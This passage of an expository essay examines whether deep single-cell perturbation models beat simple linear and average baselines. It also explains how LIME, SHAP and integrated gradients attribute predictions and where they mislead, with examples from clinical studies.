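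The ten numbers for each gene come from a principal component analysis, which summarises the main patterns in the training data. The model uses the same numbers to describe an altered gene, so it assumes that genes that respond alike also have similar effects when altered. The model is simple to fit, with 100 weights found by ridge regression, but it is harder to interpret than the additive baseline because each of the ten numbers combines many perturbations. An even simpler baseline keeps only b and predicts the average for every perturbation.

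On three CRISPRi datasets from two cell lines, no deep model consistently beat either the linear model or the average. Some earlier comparisons used weaker baselines. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original benchmark appears to have predicted no change whenever the altered gene had not been altered in its training data.

The researchers next tested whether the foundation models had learned anything useful in pretraining. They used the internal gene descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation as G in the linear model. This version predicted better than the average, but not consistently better than the linear model with descriptions from the training data alone.

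The linear model consistently beat every other method when the descriptions in P came from a large perturbation experiment in the other cell line. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. Pretraining on altered cells helped much more than pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells, which had added little. This fits the earlier example of genes A and B, which rise and fall together until an experiment alters one of them.

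### How squared error can reward the average

A baseline that predicts the average has the same answer for every gene, so it seems strange that it could be hard to beat. Part of the reason is that most perturbations change few genes. Suppose a perturbation moves 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit from their average and leaves the other 980 alone. The table compares three predictions:

| Prediction | Mean squared error, all genes | Mean squared error, the 20 genes |
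|---|---|---|
| The average for every gene | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| The right changes, with an error of 0.2 in every gene | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The right changes, plus 480 false changes of one unit | 0.48 | 0 |

Predicting the average gives a lower error over all genes than a model that has identified every real change, because the model's small errors in 980 irrelevant genes add up. A network trained to minimise this error will learn to predict values close to the average, which researchers call mode collapse.

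Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, propose a weighted error instead:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ(actualᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for genes that distinguish a perturbation from all the others. In the example, the weighted error would be close to the last column of the table, where the average does worst. The last row shows a drawback of this approach. Because the weights depend on which genes actually changed, predicting changes that never happened adds little to a model's weighted error.

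Correlation has a different problem, which is that a prediction can score well without distinguishing one perturbation from another. A common score subtracts the gene activity in untreated cells from both the prediction and the measurement, then correlates the two sets of changes. If every perturbation puts the cells under stress, the average of all perturbations contains the stress response and correlates well with each of them. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), the average scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT. But when the test was to match each prediction to the right perturbation, the average did no better than chance, because it is the same for all of them.

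### The dispute over metrics

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the apparent success came from such shared responses. In one of their ten datasets, 46% of the altered cells were in the resting and growing phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the untreated cells. Many perturbations damage chromosomes, and these cells stop dividing in response. A model can therefore score well by predicting what happens when cells stop dividing, regardless of which gene was altered. Across the ten datasets, models scored higher when the perturbations were more alike, with a correlation of 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

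Their framework, also called Systema, compares each perturbation with the average of the perturbed cells instead of with untreated cells. Removing the shared response in this way sharply lowered every method's scores, though scGPT did slightly better than the rest. Systema also checks whether a predicted profile is closer to the right perturbation than to the others, and the models barely beat the average on that test. scGPT did best on genes for basic processes such as making proteins. It could also partly distinguish perturbations that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, with an AUC of 0.73.

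In October 2025, Miller and colleagues argued in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that most of the earlier negative results were due to the metrics. They tested on 14 datasets whether each of 13 metrics could distinguish a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Mejia and colleagues had earlier obtained a good prediction by splitting cells with the same perturbation in half and using one half to predict the other. A metric that scores such a prediction hardly better than the average can't show whether a model has learned anything.

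Squared error and correlation relative to untreated cells often failed the test, while weighted and rank-based metrics did well. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline for pairs.

The reply shows that a tie with the average on squared error is weak evidence against a model, but it doesn't overturn all of the earlier results. In the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model with perturbation data from another cell line beat the average on the original error measure, so that measure could detect an improvement. The additive baseline is also informative, since it contains the measured effects of both genes, and the deep models beat it only sometimes.

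Later benchmarks suggest that whether a simple model is sufficient depends on the metric and the perturbations tested. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that the ranking of models on the Norman data depended strongly on the metric. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measures how much of the predictable signal a simple baseline captures for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases, but the share captured for individual perturbations covered the whole range. The more easy perturbations a benchmark includes, the more likely simple models are to look sufficient and the less room a complex model has to improve on them.

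### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run two public competitions on this problem. In the first, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of the effects of reducing the activity of genes in human embryonic stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models did worse than the average on absolute error, one of the three metrics. Any result worse than the average scored zero, however bad it was, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

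One of those metrics rewarded predictions that were closer to the right perturbation than to the others. Lapierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* explains how exaggerated predictions could score well on it. Suppose the right perturbation raises a gene by 1 unit and another raises it by 0.1. A correct prediction of 1 is 0.9 units closer to the right value than to the other. A prediction of 10 is also 0.9 units closer, since it is 9 units from the right value and 9.9 from the other. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both, so it gains nothing. The winning model's absolute error was more than 37 times that of the average.

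Simple models placed well in this competition. Lapierre, who had expected deep networks to win, came 38th with a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new perturbation from the training perturbations most similar to it. Lapierre measured similarity using public experiments on other cells. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a model that came 15th using a regression method from 1970. The winners combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds to perturbations, after finding that networks alone didn't consistently beat statistical baselines. A deep network from Altos Labs won a separate prize for the best average ranking across seven metrics.

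The second competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams saw only untreated cells from the test cell lines and had to predict how those cells would respond, and that six metrics decided the ranking. The results came out in November 2026. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, ahead of two independent researchers with 0.3348. The drug company Xaira, which had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, came third with 0.3263.

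The leading teams started from the measured effects of the same perturbation in other cells, then adjusted them to the new cell line. Even Xaira combined its network's output with earlier measurements and corrected the result statistically. Illumina used a form of meta-analysis to weight each earlier experiment, and could draw on its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up, who had no laboratory or pretrained model, had collected 222 public datasets.

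Arc found two faults in the leading models. They predicted that a perturbation would have very similar effects in different cell lines, with similarities between 0.77 and 0.89, but the measured similarity was only 0.55. They also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation in the validation data significantly changed between 22 and 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, so a biologist who used such a list to plan experiments would waste most of them.

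### Newer models

Deep models have improved since the first benchmarks. Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, trained a single network on many perturbation experiments, including genetic and drug perturbations. It beat GEARS, CPA, scGPT and Geneformer in every setting they tested, and also beat a no-change baseline. Its accuracy rose as they added perturbation data, which agrees with what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found for the linear model. The network can't make predictions for cell types missing from its training data.

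Linear models have improved too. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, build on a linear method called COMPASS, which divides the effect of a perturbation in a cell line into two parts:

effect ≈ strength × shared response of the cell line + part specific to the gene

The shared response is mostly stress, which is why the average is so hard to beat. COMPASS outperformed GEARS, scGPT and Arc's own network, State, in cell lines missing from the training data. Sharma and Zelezniak's version lets each cell line respond in several shared ways instead of one. It predicts better than other methods that use no outside biological knowledge, and an extension can adapt to a new cell line after only ten measured perturbations.

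An interpretable model can sometimes capture a black box's advantage. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) predicted how one type of immune cell responds to interferon, a signal that warns of viruses, from the responses of other types. Applying the average response of the other types explained 81.0% of the variation in the genes that responded most, less than a deep network called scGen did.

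The team found that the response had mostly the same direction in every cell type but varied in size. They could predict its size from how active the interferon-response genes were before treatment. Adjusting for this raised the variation explained by the simple method to 87.2%, as much as scGen explained. Biologists can directly test this relation between earlier gene activity and response size, which they could not have learned from scGen's score.

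### What prediction error leaves out

The average can't help a biologist choose which gene to alter, however low its error, because it predicts the same result for every gene. The additive baseline is more useful because it can identify pairs whose separate effects add up to a desired change. But it can't predict interactions between genes, such as the one between CCDC141 and TTN in the heart cells. Interactions made up only about 4% of the values in the Norman data, so a model could miss all of them and still have a small average error. A deep model with the same error as the additive baseline might therefore still predict interactions better, but in the 2025 tests the deep model had a larger error and also predicted interactions poorly.

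Researchers need the additive baseline to find interactions, even though it can't predict them. The 5,035 interactions in the Norman data are the measurements that differed from the baseline's predictions by more than chance would explain. *Season combinatorial intervention predictions with Salt & Peper* (2024) starts from the same idea, with an additive baseline and a deep model that extends it. In such a design, the baseline accounts for the effects of single genes, and biologists can concentrate on what remains.

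Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested whether predicted effects of altering genes could replace measured ones in working out which genes control which. They gave the predictions of four deep models to four causal discovery algorithms, which infer a network of influences from the pattern of responses. They then compared the networks with the influences seen in real experiments that altered genes.

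Networks built from the predictions of GEARS, CPA and Geneformer were not significantly better than those from a sparse linear regression fitted only to untreated cells. Arc's State did clearly better than the regression, with an F1 score of 0.462, but more than half of the real influences were still missing from its network. The deep models tended to predict similar changes in many genes for every perturbation. Rescaling the predictions to the right size closed only about 40% of the gap. Alwani and Wang attribute the rest to errors in how genes vary together, which a metric that scores one gene at a time can't detect.

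Drug researchers often face the reverse problem. They can see that a cell has changed but don't know which gene is responsible. Sharma and Zelezniak cite a benchmark in which GEARS and scGPT, built to predict the effects of known perturbations, identified the altered gene hardly better than chance. Their own method subtracts the response that all perturbations share, then compares what is left with the typical profile of each candidate gene and checks whether that gene's activity has fallen. It requires no training and identified genes in new cell lines more accurately than a deep network designed for the task. A biologist can also see whether the method picked a gene for its profile or its reduced activity, and so what to check first in the laboratory.

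## How explanations of black-box models work and where they fail

The fourth premise of the argument for simple models is that a black box with a post-hoc explanation does not serve as well as a simple model. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three of the most widely used explanation methods. All three attribute a prediction to the model's input features, but they define a feature's contribution differently.

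### LIME

A black box that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a linear model close to one patient. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Create many artificial patients by randomly varying the measurements of the patient whose prediction needs explaining.
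2. Run the black box on each of them.
3. Give each artificial patient a weight that falls with distance from the real one.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the black box's predictions, using these weights.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ w(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + penalty on the complexity of g

where f is the black box, z runs over the artificial patients and w(z) is the weight of each. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The patients' real outcomes play no part in it.

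The result depends on how fast the weights fall with distance from the patient. Suppose a black box predicts a risk of 10% for people whose activity of some gene is below 5 and 50% for everyone else, and the patient's activity is 6. If only artificial patients with activity between 5.5 and 6.5 count, they all have a predicted risk of 50%, and the gene's coefficient is zero. If those between 3 and 9 count, the coefficient is positive. Both results describe the black box correctly at their own scale. The artificial patients are also generated at random, so two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

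### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features and the winnings are the difference between this person's prediction and the average one. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction given only the values of the features in the set S. If someone reveals the features one at a time, each changes the average prediction when its turn comes. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

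φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the M! orders of the M features, and S contains the features that come before feature i.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 20%. Given only that gene A is highly active, the average is 40%. Given only that gene B is, it is 30%, and given both, 70%. With two genes there are two orders, so

φ_A = ½(40 − 20) + ½(70 − 30) = 30

φ_B = ½(30 − 20) + ½(70 − 40) = 20

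The values add up to 50 percentage points, the whole difference between 70% and 20%. But gene A alone adds 20 points and gene B alone adds 10, so the other 20 points arise only when both are active. SHAP divides this interaction equally between the genes, so a reader who sees only the values 30 and 20 cannot tell that it exists.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions with a certain set of desirable properties. One is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof doesn't determine how to calculate v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known, and that choice matters a great deal.

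Calculating SHAP values exactly quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because 20 features already have about a million possible sets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, uses only a sample of these sets. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), its approximations assume that the features are independent and the model is linear, but genes are rarely independent and black-box models are rarely linear. To rank genes for a whole study, researchers usually average the size of each gene's SHAP values over all the patients.

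### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient gives the slope of its output with respect to each input, but the slope at one point can be misleading. Suppose predicted risk rises from 10% to 60% as a gene's activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 60%. For a patient with an activity of 2, the slope is zero, although the gene accounts for 50 percentage points of the predicted risk.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the patient's input x:

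IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline, meaning a reference input rather than a simple predictor, to 1 at the patient. With a baseline activity of 0, the slope is 50 points per unit on the first half of the line and zero on the second. The average slope is therefore 25, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 50. As with SHAP, all the feature scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's.

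If the baseline activity is 1.5, perhaps because that is the population average, the slope is zero all along the line, so the gene's score is also zero. For images, researchers often use a black image as the baseline. For gene activity, they could use zero, the average of healthy people or the average of everyone, and the choice determines what the patient is compared with.

### A copy of the feature the model uses

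SHAP involves a similar choice, because calculating v(S) requires values for the features that are not in S. Interventional SHAP draws these values from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the features in S. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them only from people who have the same values for the features in S.

Suppose x₁ is 1 in half the population and 0 in the other half, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model's prediction is simply x₁. For a person with the value 1 on both, the calculation goes as follows:

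| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Given x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| Given x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Given both | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ in the third row. Interventional SHAP fills in x₁ from the whole population, where it averages 0.5, while conditional SHAP fills it in from people whose x₂ is 1, all of whom also have an x₁ of 1.

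*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the user wants to know. Interventional values are true to the model because they show which inputs it uses. They give x₂ no credit, since changing x₂ never changes the prediction. To find out which measurements carry information about the prediction, the user needs conditional values, which are true to the data. These split the credit because a person who knew only x₂ could predict the output perfectly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent, and they want every study that publishes attributions to state such choices.

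Both versions have a drawback. Interventional SHAP runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with an x₂ of 1 and an x₁ of 0. That is harmless here, but a flexible model can predict almost anything for combinations absent from its training data. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that such extrapolation can distort the results. Conditional SHAP gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received substantial credit, although it was not an input to the model.

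Interventional and conditional feature rankings were compared on two tasks. In the first, the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default were ranked, and the top features were then set to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings, because conditional rankings included features that had no effect on the model's predictions.

The second task resembled the gene study. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random as the true causes, and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by SHAP values. This time conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because the lasso had dropped some true causes in favour of near-duplicates and conditional SHAP gave the dropped genes a share of the credit.

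An elastic net with interventional SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP, because an elastic net spreads weight over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the correlations for conditional SHAP took six hours. Researchers looking for candidate genes could therefore get much the same benefit by using a different simple model. However, the simulated response was a plain sum of gene effects, so the test provides little evidence about diseases in which genes interact.

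Neither interventional nor conditional SHAP shows what would happen to a patient if a drug changed a gene. If gene A drives both the disease and gene B, but the model uses only B, interventional SHAP attributes the prediction entirely to B. Conditional SHAP also assigns importance to A, but it does the same for every other gene that rises and falls with B.

### Testing faithfulness and stability

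Researchers commonly test an explanation's faithfulness by replacing a random set of features with their average values and measuring how much the prediction changes. They repeat this for many sets and calculate the correlation between the change and the sum of the explanation's scores for the replaced features. If the explanation matches the model, sets with high total scores should produce large changes.

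Researchers test an explanation's stability by generating it again after a small change. They can slightly alter the patient's measurements, give the explanation method a new random seed, or retrain the model with a new seed.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, checked whether such tests can detect a bad explanation. They expressed each explanation as one curve per feature, then damaged it by adding noise or by shuffling the values along each curve. Shuffling attaches the right effect sizes to the wrong feature values. The correlation test rated the intact explanation better 98% of the time, and a stability test did so 96%. Infidelity, another established faithfulness measure, rated the intact explanation better than the shuffled one only 35% of the time.

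Two measures that give higher scores to short or concentrated explanations did worse than chance at every level of damage, because noise tends to inflate a few features relative to the rest. An explanation that lists three genes is easier to read than one that lists thirty, but its brevity is not evidence that it describes the model correctly.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for biology, because SHAP measures how much each feature changes a model's output, whether or not that output is accurate. Molnar and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict a random outcome from 20 features of pure noise. The model overfitted and relied on a number of the features, and SHAP correctly gave them importance. Shuffling each feature in test data, as Breiman did, showed that none of the 20 improved the predictions.

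Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. Suppose genes A and B are interchangeable. Some random seeds produce a model that relies more on A, and others produce one that relies more on B. A faithful ranking therefore changes with the seed, while a ranking that always puts A first is wrong for half the models. The remaining option is to call the genes tied.

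Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1% and left interchangeable features tied. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a simple model. By their measure, the imbalance between two correlated features is greatest for the lasso, which can drop one of them completely, and it shrinks in a random forest as trees are added.

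### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared little about the exact scores and much more about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

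The researchers defined measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. If one method ranks the top genes as A, B, C, D and E and another ranks them as A, C, B, F and G, feature agreement is 60% and rank agreement is 20%.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three others based on gradients. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90, but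 the correlation between integrated gradients and a method that averages gradients was 0.001 across individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, the methods that report a slope agreed with each other, as did those that multiply a slope by a distance from a baseline, but the two groups disagreed strongly. In the example of the gene whose effect levels off, the slope is 0 and integrated gradients gives 50 points, and both are correct. But disagreement was worse in a dataset with 20 features than in the one with seven, and similar or worse for neural networks compared with logistic regression. Omics models have thousands of features and involve complex computation, so researchers who use only one method may never notice how much their gene list depends on that method.

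Few people have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues asked users how they resolve such conflicts, in 86% of the responses users described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

### The impossibility theorem

Users often take a feature's positive attribution score to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that neither conclusion follows.

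Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated, since it gave x₂ credit in a model that used only x₁.

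There are two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range around the patient that the user wants to know about, which it nearly always does. The class of models must be rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of ordinary neural networks is.

An example with one gene shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline has an activity of 0 and a predicted risk of 10%, and the patient has an activity of 1 and a predicted risk of 60%. Completeness fixes the gene's score at 50 points, the difference between the two risks, however the risk changes in between. In one model, risk might climb steadily from 10% to 60%, so slightly lowering the patient's gene activity would lower the predicted risk. In a second, risk might climb to 90% at an activity of 0.5 and then fall to 60%, so the same change would raise it. In a third, risk might reach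 60% at 0.8 and stay there, so the change would have no effect. The score is 50 points in all three models. Each could be an additive model, in which case a reader could see the difference by looking at the gene's curve.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the patient. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a model of one kind, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one of the other kind. Then

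specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 50% for both, so no rule can promise more than guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so scores could still be informative about the models people actually train. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and tried to use the scores to predict how the output would respond to small changes in one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

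The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which the scores are reliable. Where it does apply, the scores still correctly account for the difference from the baseline, as the 50 points do, but a user can't predict the effect of a change from them without knowing more about the model.

A researcher who wants to know how a model responds to a change can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. Five random runs are enough to detect, at least 92% of the time, whether altering one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. When ten features are altered together, a success rate of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing genes one at a time therefore takes far fewer runs than searching through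 all their combinations.

### Rudin's case against explanations

Rudin argues more generally that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. Any explanation of a model too complicated to read must therefore differ from it on some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and users who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the explanation for any input.

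An explanation that matches a model's predictions perfectly can still be wrong about which variables the model uses. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system used by American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Correlation is also why conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index.

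Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that make their own predictions, such as LIME's linear model or a small tree that imitates a forest. A SHAP value makes no prediction. In the earlier example, gene A's average contribution was indeed 30 points, although that figure leaves out the interaction with gene B. A summary can be accurate even if it omits most of the model. Rudin partly accepts this, and would rename many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Readers make mistakes when they draw conclusions that the summary doesn't support, such as those that Bilodeau and colleagues rule out.

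Users can also find out where an imitation fails. A black box gives a prediction for any input, so a researcher can compare its predictions with the imitation's on as many real or artificial patients as necessary. This would locate the 10% of cases in which the two disagree. It would not reveal the error about race, because the imitation's predictions match even though it uses the wrong features. Changing a person's recorded race and running the black box again would reveal that error, but this requires access to the model.

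Another reply is that science often uses models that are false but useful. Physicists treat gas molecules as points, and Oh and Jin cite philosophers who hold that the value of such an idealisation doesn't depend on its accuracy alone. But physicists know what the ideal gas model leaves out and that it fails at high pressure. The limits of a list of SHAP values are unknown unless someone has tested it. A sparse linear model is also an approximation, since no organism works as a weighted sum of eight genes. Rudin objects that explaining a black box adds a second approximation to the first. Researchers can measure how much this matters in practice.

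### Turning explanations into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer reasoned that an accurate account of a model's workings should contain enough information to reconstruct its output. For SHAP, they did this in three steps:

1. Calculate SHAP values for a sample of the training cases.
2. For each feature, divide the cases into about 20 groups by the feature's value and average the SHAP values in each group, which gives a curve.
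3. For a new case, read each feature's curve at that case's value and add up the results.

Apart from the overall level, nothing in the predictor is fitted to the outcomes, so its accuracy reflects what the explanation contains. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Averaged over these four and over the public classification datasets in the study, the AUCs were as follows:

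| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

A partial dependence curve shows a model's average prediction at each value of one feature. LIME did worst partly because its penalty shrinks the coefficients, as the lasso's does. LIME's curves matched the black box much better after rescaling.

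Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and its explanation was almost as informative about the outcome, so a user could get the better accuracy without losing much insight.

That conclusion is fair for prediction, but for discovery the same results favour the additive model. A researcher who reads the SHAP curves learns, at best, about as much as the additive model's own curves would show. The additive model's curves also describe it exactly, while the SHAP curves accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. The black box's advantage of 0.017 over the additive model probably comes mostly from interactions, which single-feature curves can't show. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible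 additive summary of a model, and that this summary loses exactly the variation that no additive description could capture.

As in the clinical comparisons, the gap in AUC suggests that the simpler model leaves something out. Identifying what is missing requires a method that can show interactions, as the pairwise terms in the pneumonia model do. The study did not test these.

Only a few of the datasets were medical, and each dataset had between 5 and 57 features. Single-feature curves would be much less accurate relative to a black box than they were here if the outcome depended mainly on combinations of features, as it does with raw DNA.

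### Possible and actual mechanisms

Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect predictor with a perfectly faithful explanation would supply only candidate hypotheses. Using a distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, they class these hypotheses as how-possibly explanations, which identify a process that could produce the outcome, rather than how-actually explanations, which identify the process that does.

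In the COVID-19 radiographs, researchers could tell whether a network relies on disease or on posture from a single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person. If illness and posture always go together, collecting more images won't turn up such a patient, so researchers have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires them to already know something about the disease or the ward.

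One objection is that researchers could restrict a model to forms that match the known causes of a disease, and a faithful explanation would then have to describe real structure. Oh and Jin grant this but reply that the structure comes from the researchers' assumptions, not from the model's accuracy. The model can still work differently from the organism at any level of detail finer than the assumptions specify.

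Their reply also applies to simple models. If a research group fits a weighted sum of eight genes and concludes that the genes act separately, it has restated its own assumption, because a weighted sum always adds each gene's effect separately. The data determined only the choice of genes and their weights.

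## Explanations in clinical research

Many recent clinical papers that use machine learning follow the same steps. The researchers take a table of patient records, train several kinds of model and keep the one with the highest AUC, often an ensemble of boosted trees. They then plot the features ranked by SHAP importance. In the discussion, they describe the top features as risk factors or even targets for treatment.

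Standard advice is now to choose the best model and then interpret its clinical features with SHAP or LIME, as *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends. In that paper's example, a study of 52,554 intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, the five most influential predictors included sedative use. Doctors often sedate patients who need a ventilator, so sedative use may simply mark the sickest patients.

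### What reviews have found

*The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that explained a model of health records after training it. Of these, 51 tried XGBoost and 63 used SHAP. Most of the studies emphasised causal reasoning as a purpose of the explanations, especially those of COVID-19, which were done when doctors still knew little about the disease.

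The review left out studies without such explanations, so it doesn't show how common they are in medical machine learning. They are still rare in some fields. Only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used any explanation method, as did only 16 of the 169 in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

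Caterson and colleagues found several recurring faults. Only one of the studies that used SHAP or LIME reported the settings it used. SHAP often ranked features differently than shuffling each feature did, and the studies seldom discussed why. Six studies explained their black box with a simpler model that imitated it, but only one measured how good the imitation was. In that study, the imitation captured 68% of the variation in one black box's predictions and 57% in another's. In a different study, researchers concluded from a small tree imitating a random forest that people who failed to identify all three animals in a cognitive test had a 95% chance of developing dementia.

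Few researchers test their explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 387 ultrasound studies and found such a test in only 17. Ten asked experts to judge the explanations, four measured faithfulness or stability, and three assessed clinical usefulness. Shi and colleagues worked mostly from abstracts, so they may have missed tests that appear only in the full papers.

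*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* lists 92 cardiology papers that did not evaluate their explanations. According to *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), that was 43% of the studies in the review, and another 37% only compared their explanations with earlier literature. Such a comparison is a poor test for discovery, because a misleading feature will pass if it is already known to accompany the disease and a real but unexpected cause will fail.

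### A model of drug safety reports

*Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections* shows how a SHAP ranking can reflect both biology and record-keeping. The researchers used reports from FAERS, the American drug regulator's database of suspected side effects, to train a model to predict which reports described a death or a life-threatening event. Of the reports, 15.4% did. The model's AUC was 0.817, which many researchers would present as good performance.

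Five of the top 20 features by SHAP value described the report rather than the patient:

- the year of the report
- the number of reactions it listed
- whether it came from the United States
- whether a physician had submitted it
- whether it named the antibiotic as the main suspect

These features can predict severity without affecting it. For example, someone reporting a death may document the case more thoroughly and list more reactions. The model can then use the number of reactions listed to predict severity, and SHAP can correctly show that it does, even though the length of the list did not cause the death.

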